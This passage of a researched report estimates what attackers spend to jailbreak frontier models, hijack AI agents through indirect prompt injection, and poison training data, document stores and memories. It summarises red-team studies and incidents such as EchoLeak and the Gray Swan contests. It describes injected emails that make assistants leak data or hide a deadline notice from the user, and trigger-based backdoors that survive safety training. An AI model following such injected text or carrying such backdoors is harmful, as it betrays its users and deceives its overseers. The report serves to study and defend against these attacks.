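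The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, describes the dollar figures as the cost of API credits for queries. The figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would also have to collect the building blocks, write the software and judge the results. Timm and colleagues therefore offer the figures as a way to compare models, not as an absolute price.

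The $58 also did not necessarily buy an attack that works in every subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attack on Grok that did, but the full paper counts a jailbreak as universal even if it works in only one subject. Grok was cheapest to jailbreak in hacking, at $24. In biology, the expert-guided search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although it had found ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. That fits the UK institute's finding that developers tend to defend biology best.

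The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, and depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations broke a model, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5 percent of the time. A search ten times as long that also found none would have supported a much higher bound, even though the model was no stronger.

Most importantly, FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. It left out methods that adjust after a refusal and try again, partly because they would have been too expensive to run across so many combinations. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though the UK institute had broken that model in six hours. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol within days of its launch, though the institute's testers had repeatedly broken earlier configurations in testing for that launch. The leaderboard is good at identifying weakly defended models, but it can't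 measure how much effort it would take to break the strong ones.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Even experts can disagree about whether somebody has broken a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after what it described as extensive testing by its own staff and outsiders. The system sends requests that touch sensitive areas of hacking or biology to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 with the help of several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what appeared to be the model's internal instructions.

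Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. After examining the examples, it said that some of the output hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public. The company argued that nearly all language models can be coaxed past their conversational refusals, a known weakness that doesn't disable the separate classifiers guarding against the worst uses. It also said that a review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone getting past those safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

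Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the ordinary sense, it is a jailbreak if a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse, even if the answer would be no use to a criminal. Anthropic was asking whether anyone had beaten all the layers and obtained meaningful help. Its draft severity scale follows the same logic, giving a zero to hacking jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's abilities. Pliny's screenshots could show a real success against the first layer without showing one against the rest. Outsiders had little chance of settling the matter because only Anthropic could search its usage records.

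The US government issued an export-control directive on June 12, and Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) blames Pliny's jailbreak, while AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic's safeguards now address. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the restrictions, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Whichever jailbreak was responsible, it kept a leading model off the market for almost three weeks, and the size of that loss was unrelated to what the finder had spent.

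Hall writes for 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells tools for testing AI systems. It runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. By its count, 130 worked against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5 before the suspension cut the test short. The decline suggests that attackers could reuse fewer known jailbreaks with each release. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, since a developer can block known jailbreaks one by one without making new ones harder to invent. The post doesn't give the catalogue's size, so readers can't calculate success rates from these counts.

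### Breaking a model one answer at a time

An attacker who wants a single forbidden answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested how often automated attacks could extract individual answers from three Anthropic models. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. Five AI judges from different companies then reviewed the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

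| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that adapts to the target's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals (partial coverage) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Attacks that adapted to the target's replies did much better and took little persistence. In the branching search, about half of the initial successes against both Fable models came at the first step.

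The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the most vulnerable to the two types of attack tried on all three models. These attacks succeeded 8.2 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.7 percent for Fable 5. The simplest attack, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback, worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the difference.

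Fable 5's advantage came partly from not answering, because it replied to only 56 percent of the attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. When the models did reply, the branching search succeeded about 10 percent of the time against both. That similarity matters for judging the model's behaviour, but an empty reply is still a failed attempt for the attacker.

The models also differed in which kinds of misuse they were most vulnerable to. Attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded 22 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against the Fable models. Attempts to get help with psychological manipulation succeeded 46 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. A company choosing a model would learn more from the results for the misuse it fears than from any overall ranking.

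These rates depend heavily on who judges the answers. In the original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, a panel of three judges put the strongest attack's success rate at 11.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.1 percent for Fable 5. The stricter panel of five lowered those figures to 8.5 and 5.0 percent. Franco did not simulate the output filters and monitoring used in commercial products, which would reduce success further. FAR.AI defined success differently, requiring the same attack to work on three-quarters of the requests in a subject, so Franco could get hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5 while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks.

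### When the attacker holds the weights

The effort described so far is for attacking a model that the developer still runs. An attacker who has the weights faces no classifiers or account monitoring, only the trained refusals.

Those safeguards take little work to remove because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Further training can reverse this change with far less work than teaching a model chemistry or programming from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques do this cheaply. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer also can't patch or recall copies that other people hold.

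Researchers now routinely use such models. Franco ran two of them locally to write attacks, and Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of their harmful test questions.

An attacker who can fine-tune a hosted model has some of the power that downloaded weights would give. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that combining jailbreaks with fine-tuning removed safeguards more effectively than fine-tuning on harmful data alone, in both proprietary and open-weight models. A provider that offers fine-tuning can still inspect the training examples, keep its classifiers running and close the account, but nobody can do this once the attacker has downloaded the weights.

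Developers of open models could instead try removing certain harmful material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill while preserving useful ones. But when it assessed the approach for open-weight protein models in October 2026, it found that the protection might not survive fine-tuning. An attacker with suitable data may be able to teach the model what its developer left out.

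Removing a model's refusals does not make it cheaper to run. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the security company F5. At one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a single graphics processor holds. An attacker who wants a very large model without safeguards therefore spends more on renting hardware than on getting around defences.

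An attacker who uses an open model also has to accept somewhat older capabilities. The UK institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Someone who can't jailbreak today's best closed model may be able to get similar help from an open one within a year.

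## What does it take to hijack an AI agent through the content it reads?

To hijack an agent, an attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read and wording that makes the model act on it. They don't need hacking skill or an account on the target system. In two large public contests, about one attempt in 30 succeeded, averaged over many models. The best models of 2026 are far harder to hijack, but an automated attacker that has practised on a task can still succeed nearly every time if it gets enough tries.

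### Orders and data in one stream

The software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the tools' output into one long text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are text too. Training teaches the model to give the user's request more weight than a sentence in somebody's email, but the right wording can overcome that tendency. Ordinary software can separate commands from data more reliably. For example, a database can take a customer's name in a slot whose contents it never runs as a command.

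Telling the model to ignore all instructions in documents wouldn't work, because useful documents often contain them. An invoice includes payment instructions, and a software project includes instructions for running its tests. The model has to determine which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker writes text to influence that decision.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the attack and named it indirect prompt injection. In one demonstration, on a mock search engine built on GPT-4, they put a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It made the model run a search that returned a second, longer set of instructions. An attacker who controls only a sentence or two of a page can therefore put the remaining instructions elsewhere. The team also succeeded with an encoded instruction and with one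 inside an image.

### From a received email to a leaked document

Suppose an outsider wants the price list that the company in the running example is about to offer a customer. The outsider emails an employee, with instructions to the assistant hidden in the message. The price list leaks only if all of the following hold:

1. The email gets past the spam filter and into the mailbox.
2. The assistant reads it, because the employee asks for something that brings it up, such as a summary of the morning's mail.
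3. The model acts on the outsider's text.
4. The assistant has permission to open the price list, and can find it from the outsider's description.
5. The assistant has a way to get the contents out. It might send an email, or request a web address with the data written into it, which whoever runs that site can then read.
6. No filter blocks the attempt, and nobody notices in time to stop it.

Only the third condition is about fooling the model. The others depend mostly on how the company has set up its assistant.

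Sending a malicious email costs almost nothing, and the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one message sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Most of the attacker's effort goes into finding wording that works, and how much effort that takes depends on whether they can test it first. If the company uses a standard commercial product, the attacker can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own mailbox without the company seeing. If the company built its assistant in-house, the attacker has to guess what its tools are called and what they can do.

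### EchoLeak

In 2025 Aim Security found such a chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world attack of this kind to target a production system without needing a click from the victim.

The attack on Copilot required four things, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026): an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and a way to send data out. In the researchers' demonstration, Copilot fetched data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both said that exploiting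 it required no privileges and no user action.

An earlier flaw in the same product worked only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in that link. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. EchoLeak required no click, so an attacker no longer had to deceive the user as well as the model.

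Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in its hosted service, which blocked the attack for every customer at once. ShadowLeak, reported in June 2025, worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

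Researchers found both flaws before anyone reported victims. Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and the ShadowLeak disclosure gave no evidence of a public campaign. The two cases therefore show what skilled researchers could do with a real product, but they don't show how much skill criminals have.

### What contestants managed

Gray Swan has run large public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the first, which the UK AI Security Institute sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, for which the institute helped design the scenarios.

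| | First contest (spring 2025) | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The organisers paid roughly $3 in prizes per success in the first contest and $5 in the second. As with any bounty, these figures don't measure what the contestants spent to succeed.

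The first contest allowed both direct attacks, typed into the chat, and indirect ones, planted in data such as log files. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct ones. The gap was wider when the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, at 36.8 percent compared with 4.2 percent. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

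The second contest covered only indirect attacks and set a harder task. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A message disguised as marketing makes the assistant mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees an ordinary list of emails.

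The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, so contestants weren't running out of ideas by the end.

An attack that works on a strong model can often be reused on others. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One contestant wrote every version of a template that presented the exchange to the model as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

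Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues note that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn this, and they treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent.

### Are more capable models harder to fool?

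In both contests, a model's capability barely predicted how well it resisted attacks. Using data from the first, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability, measured by a test of difficult science questions called GPQA, explains only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success in the second, which gives almost the same R². With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.3).

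The link between capability and resistance to attacks is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist better, but that pattern did not last. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, with the safeguards switched off, attacks succeeded 0.93 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7 percent against Mythos 5, which is much stronger at hacking tasks.

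### Defences that fail against an attacker who adapts

Many published defences against prompt injection were reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such results mostly reflect weak tests. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences, two aimed mainly at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time.

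Two of the defences add to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. When tested on a fixed list of known attacks, the defences held attack success rates to as low as 1 percent. Nasr and colleagues then used a language model to repeatedly vary the wordings that had come closest to working, and the success rate rose above 95 percent against both defences. One successful method presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

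Training a model on examples of attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, but the adaptive search raised it to 96 percent.

Separate detectors, which scan incoming text for injections, missed more than 90 percent of attacks in three cases and 71 percent in the fourth. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real policy messages.

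MELON, one of the 12 defenses, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same actions both times, the instructions for them must have come from the data. The search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without any information about how the defense worked. Given full details of the method, the search found instructions that applied only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

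These results show that the defences can be beaten, but give little indication of the resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing and, in some tests, feedback such as the detector's own confidence score. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a bank, but an amateur may not be willing to pay for a day on a cluster. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

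In late 2025, people were still better than software at hijacking AI agents through the content the agents read. More than 500 people took part in an online competition against the same kinds of defence that an automated search was tested on. In a selected set of cases, the competitors collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

### One attempt or two hundred

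Developers now report how often prompt injections succeed in the system cards for new models, and the rates have fallen fast on some tests. In the table, the results for Opus 4.5, from late 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. The later rows come from Anthropic's system cards of July and September 2026.

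| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks chosen by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 5, attacks from later Gray Swan contests | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test as Opus 5 | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Fable 5.1, enlarged version of that test | 0.1% | 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 |

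The tests differ too much for a simple ranking. Opus 4.6 looks vulnerable in the table, but none of 200 attempts to hijack it in a restricted coding environment succeeded. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in July and 4.8 percent in September, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had changed the test conditions.

The one-attempt figure applies to an attacker who sends one email to one company and can't tell whether it worked. The figure for repeated attempts applies if the attacker can keep trying, or can test attacks on a copy of the product and send only the version that succeeded.

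Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 percent chance of success per attempt would mean a more than 99 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The rate for Opus 4.5 was only 63 percent, presumably because, as with jailbreaks, some tasks were much harder than others.

Both kinds of figure also depend on how good the attacker is. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practises on 40 coding tasks against earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each task against a new model. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions against Fable 5.1, with and without "probes", safeguards that inspect what the tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

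| Attacker and defence | Successful attempts | Tasks broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier attacker, probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they protected only two of the 40 tasks. They would greatly help a company whose attacker gets one try, but would barely help if the attacker gets 200. Changing only the attacker raised the attack's success rate against Opus 5 without probes from 2.68 to 90.93 percent.

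Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. This argument is sound for a company's private assistant but weaker for a popular coding tool, which any attacker can install and study on their own computer.

In the same tests, a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent work to a model that was easier to hijack. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 hands requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8, and coding tasks often trigger this. Every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

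### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A company can still make the attack harder by blocking one of the other steps it depends on.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant reads half of the outsider's emails, the model follows the instructions in 2 percent of those it reads, and in half of those cases it finds the price list and sends it out. One email in 200 then causes a leak. A better model that followed the instructions in only 0.2 percent would cut the rate to one in 2,000. The existing model would have the same rate if the wrapper required the employee's approval before sending anything to a new address and the employee wrongly approved one time in ten. If the assistant had no way to send anything out, no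 number of emails would cause a leak, even if the model followed every instruction.

Sending 2,000 emails costs an attacker little money. The main added difficulty is the risk of detection, because that many strange emails to one company give its spam filter and staff many more chances to notice the attack.

Each restriction takes something away from honest users:

- Fewer tools. An assistant that can read mail but not send it can't email the price list to anyone. Employees then have to send every reply themselves.
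- Limits on outbound connections. Amazon closed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, as *Trust No AI* reports. Users lost a convenience, and attackers lost the channel. An assistant that can write only to approved addresses is no use for answering a new customer.
- Confirmation of risky actions. The attacker must now deceive the employee too. But people who see 40 requests a day soon approve them without reading, and the 2024 Copilot flaw relied on exactly the kind of click that people make without thinking.
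- Separation of untrusted text from decisions. The wrapper can fix the list of steps from the employee's request before the model reads any mail, so an email can't add a step. Nor can the assistant then respond to a genuine email that calls for one.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend restrictions of the last kind, on the grounds that training alone hasn't removed weaknesses that so many models share.

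Software can also do some of the confirming. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, so an attack has to get past a check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. In browser tests, professional testers' attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards, and in none with auto mode on. Opus 5 also had no successful attacks across 129 scenarios in July. These are good results, but the attacks used on Fable 5.1 came from earlier testing against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had tuned them to beat auto mode. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also stopped nearly all attacks until somebody tuned attacks to beat them.

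Restrictions on sending data out don't prevent harm that an agent can do within its ordinary duties. The contest scenario with the deadline notice needed no outbound connection or unusual permission, because marking messages as read is part of an email assistant's job. To prevent that, the company would have to make employees confirm even trivial actions, and the assistant would then save them little or no work.

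## What does it take to poison what a system learns or looks up?

Poisoning can cost very little, but the attacker's chance of success depends heavily on where the poisoned material goes. Such material persists, unlike a hidden instruction in an email, which usually works only while the assistant is reading that email. A single click by the victim may be enough to plant a false memory, and a handful of documents can corrupt a document store. Poisoning a leading model's training data is slower and far less certain to work.

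| Target | Access the attacker needs | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A place to publish material that a developer will collect | When the developer trains and releases a new model | The life of the model, unless later training removes it |
| Document store | Permission to add or edit a document, or a public source that the store copies | Once the system has indexed the document | Until somebody removes the document |
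| Saved memory | A link, page or file that the victim's assistant will process | In a later conversation on a related subject | Until the user deletes the memory |

### Buying a piece of a dataset

Buying lapsed web addresses works as an attack because publishers of large image datasets often release only the images' addresses and captions. Storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Users then download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later.

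Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They also bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets and, over six months, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The $60 buys the cheapest images, which may not be the most useful. To test the effect on a model, the researchers looked for images with suitable captions on domains that cost up to $1,000 in total. They replaced 1,000 of these images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 percent of the time.

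Developers also train models on regular snapshots of Wikipedia, which copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. Moderators might undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would keep it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if bans and limits on editing didn't stop them.

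Some of this has since been fixed. Six datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the image does, and the most popular download tool can check it. The check stops the attack for anyone who uses it, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Many of the others had probably been resized or compressed. Three datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or giving moderators time to correct a snapshot before its release. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem.

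### Why 250 documents matter more than a percentage

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls. This made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

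The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent, poisoning the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length, and more for a larger dataset. With a constant number, the attacker's work stays the same as developers collect more of the web, and there are more places to plant a document.

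However, gibberish is a fairly harmless result. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without first training the model to be an assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

They did plant a harmful backdoor at the later fine-tuning stage, training the model to answer dangerous requests that included a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But fine-tuning data usually comes from the developer's own staff and contractors, so an attacker would need access that publishing a web page doesn't give.

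Two studies from 2026 show that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not always stay constant as the dataset grows. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tested a subtler fine-tuning attack, success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poison more effective. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. All the requests for these lists came from a user called Michael, and none of the lists contained German. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72 percent of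 the time and everyone else in English.

The backdoor probably depends on the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. If every example mentions Michael, nothing in the data shows that the name matters. A developer could therefore test a suspicious batch of data on its own, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

### A harmful backdoor takes more

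Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent download and run a program from an attacker's server when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the mass of web text from which a model first learns, and then used clean data to turn the model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

They used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to get the agent to read. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. An attack counted as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

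| Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Success with file-path trigger | Success with rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | Not run | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | Not run | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.00005% | 0% | Not run |

The top row averages three training runs and the others are single runs, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.4 percent means little. Across three model sizes and both triggers, 250 documents failed to produce the harmful action in any of five runs. The same number reliably produced gibberish, but it was far too small for a harmful action, at least in models of this size.

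The strong version of the backdoor, however, survived all later training. With the file-path trigger, its success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last, and the safety training in between made almost no difference. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor. Success rose with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Larger models might need fewer poisoned documents, but nobody has published an experiment that settles this.

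Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend for poison that trains models to favour one brand over another. Smaller models kept more of the effect after clean fine-tuning. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1 percent of the text raised the preference for the attacker's brand by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. Whether poison survives later training seems to depend on what it trains the model to do and how, so neither result can be safely applied to the other kind of attack.

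### What the $60 leaves out

An attacker who can't buy a domain on a published list has to get material into a dataset some other way. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of doing so through comments on web pages, using a simulation rather than posting any. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters that remove poor or non-English pages. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

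At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Only a little over 6,000 of those pages would have comment sections, which is a manageable number for automated posting. Placing the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack would take nearly 13 million comments, and a larger dataset would require more if the attack's success depends on the percentage of documents that are poisoned.

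Even these figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. They don't account for the websites' own spam defences. The planted comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Planting poison in advertisements didn't work because their content never reached the extracted text.

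The attacker then has to wait, because poisoned training data can't change a model that is already in use, only a later one. Collecting COYO-700M, another image dataset that Carlini and colleagues studied, took almost a year, and a developer still had to download it, then train and release a model. An attacker using expired domains must keep paying for them in the meantime.

Finally, the attacker may never find out why an attack failed. They can test whether the backdoor works by trying the trigger on the released model, but if it fails, the crawler could have missed the pages, a filter could have removed them or later training could have erased the effect. The attacker can rehearse by training a model privately, but that costs much more than $60. Pretraining Hu and colleagues' largest model took 16 graphics processors four and a half days, which would cost about $5,000 at an assumed rental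 price of $3 per processor-hour. That rehearsal would still use a small model and a guessed training recipe.

### Corrupting the document store

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The software ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and gives the model the top few. *ShieldRAG* (2026) explains that a planted document must rank high enough to reach the model, and the model must then accept its claims over those in any genuine documents. Even without an instruction in it, a false page that closely resembles the question can do damage just by pushing genuine evidence off the list. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines this danger.

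In the running example, a contractor who can edit the company's document store could add a page with false payment terms for a supplier. The assistant might start repeating those terms the same day to anyone who asked about that supplier. If the contractor can also use the assistant, they can check whether the attack worked by asking it one question.

The best-known attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents per target question, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). But earlier studies usually gave the model only five documents to read, as *InceptionRAG* (2026) points out, which favored the attacker because the planted documents could fill all five places. *InceptionRAG* set a harder test, in which the attacker planted two passages per question in a collection of 8.8 million documents and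 the model read ten passages.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) measured two other obstacles, competition from genuine documents and detection by people. The researchers planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and varied the size of the collection. The attack became less successful overall as the collection grew, because each planted document had to compete with more genuine ones. Ten people with research experience in language processing also judged 600 documents, 150 of each kind. They flagged 56.7 percent of PoisonedRAG's documents but only 14.7 percent of the new attack's. A company that reviewed every new document would have caught over half of PoisonedRAG's, though few companies can afford such a review.

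Unlike a training backdoor, these attacks also require the attacker to guess the subject of each question and write at least one document for it. Corrupting a thousand unrelated answers therefore takes at least a thousand documents.

### Planting a memory

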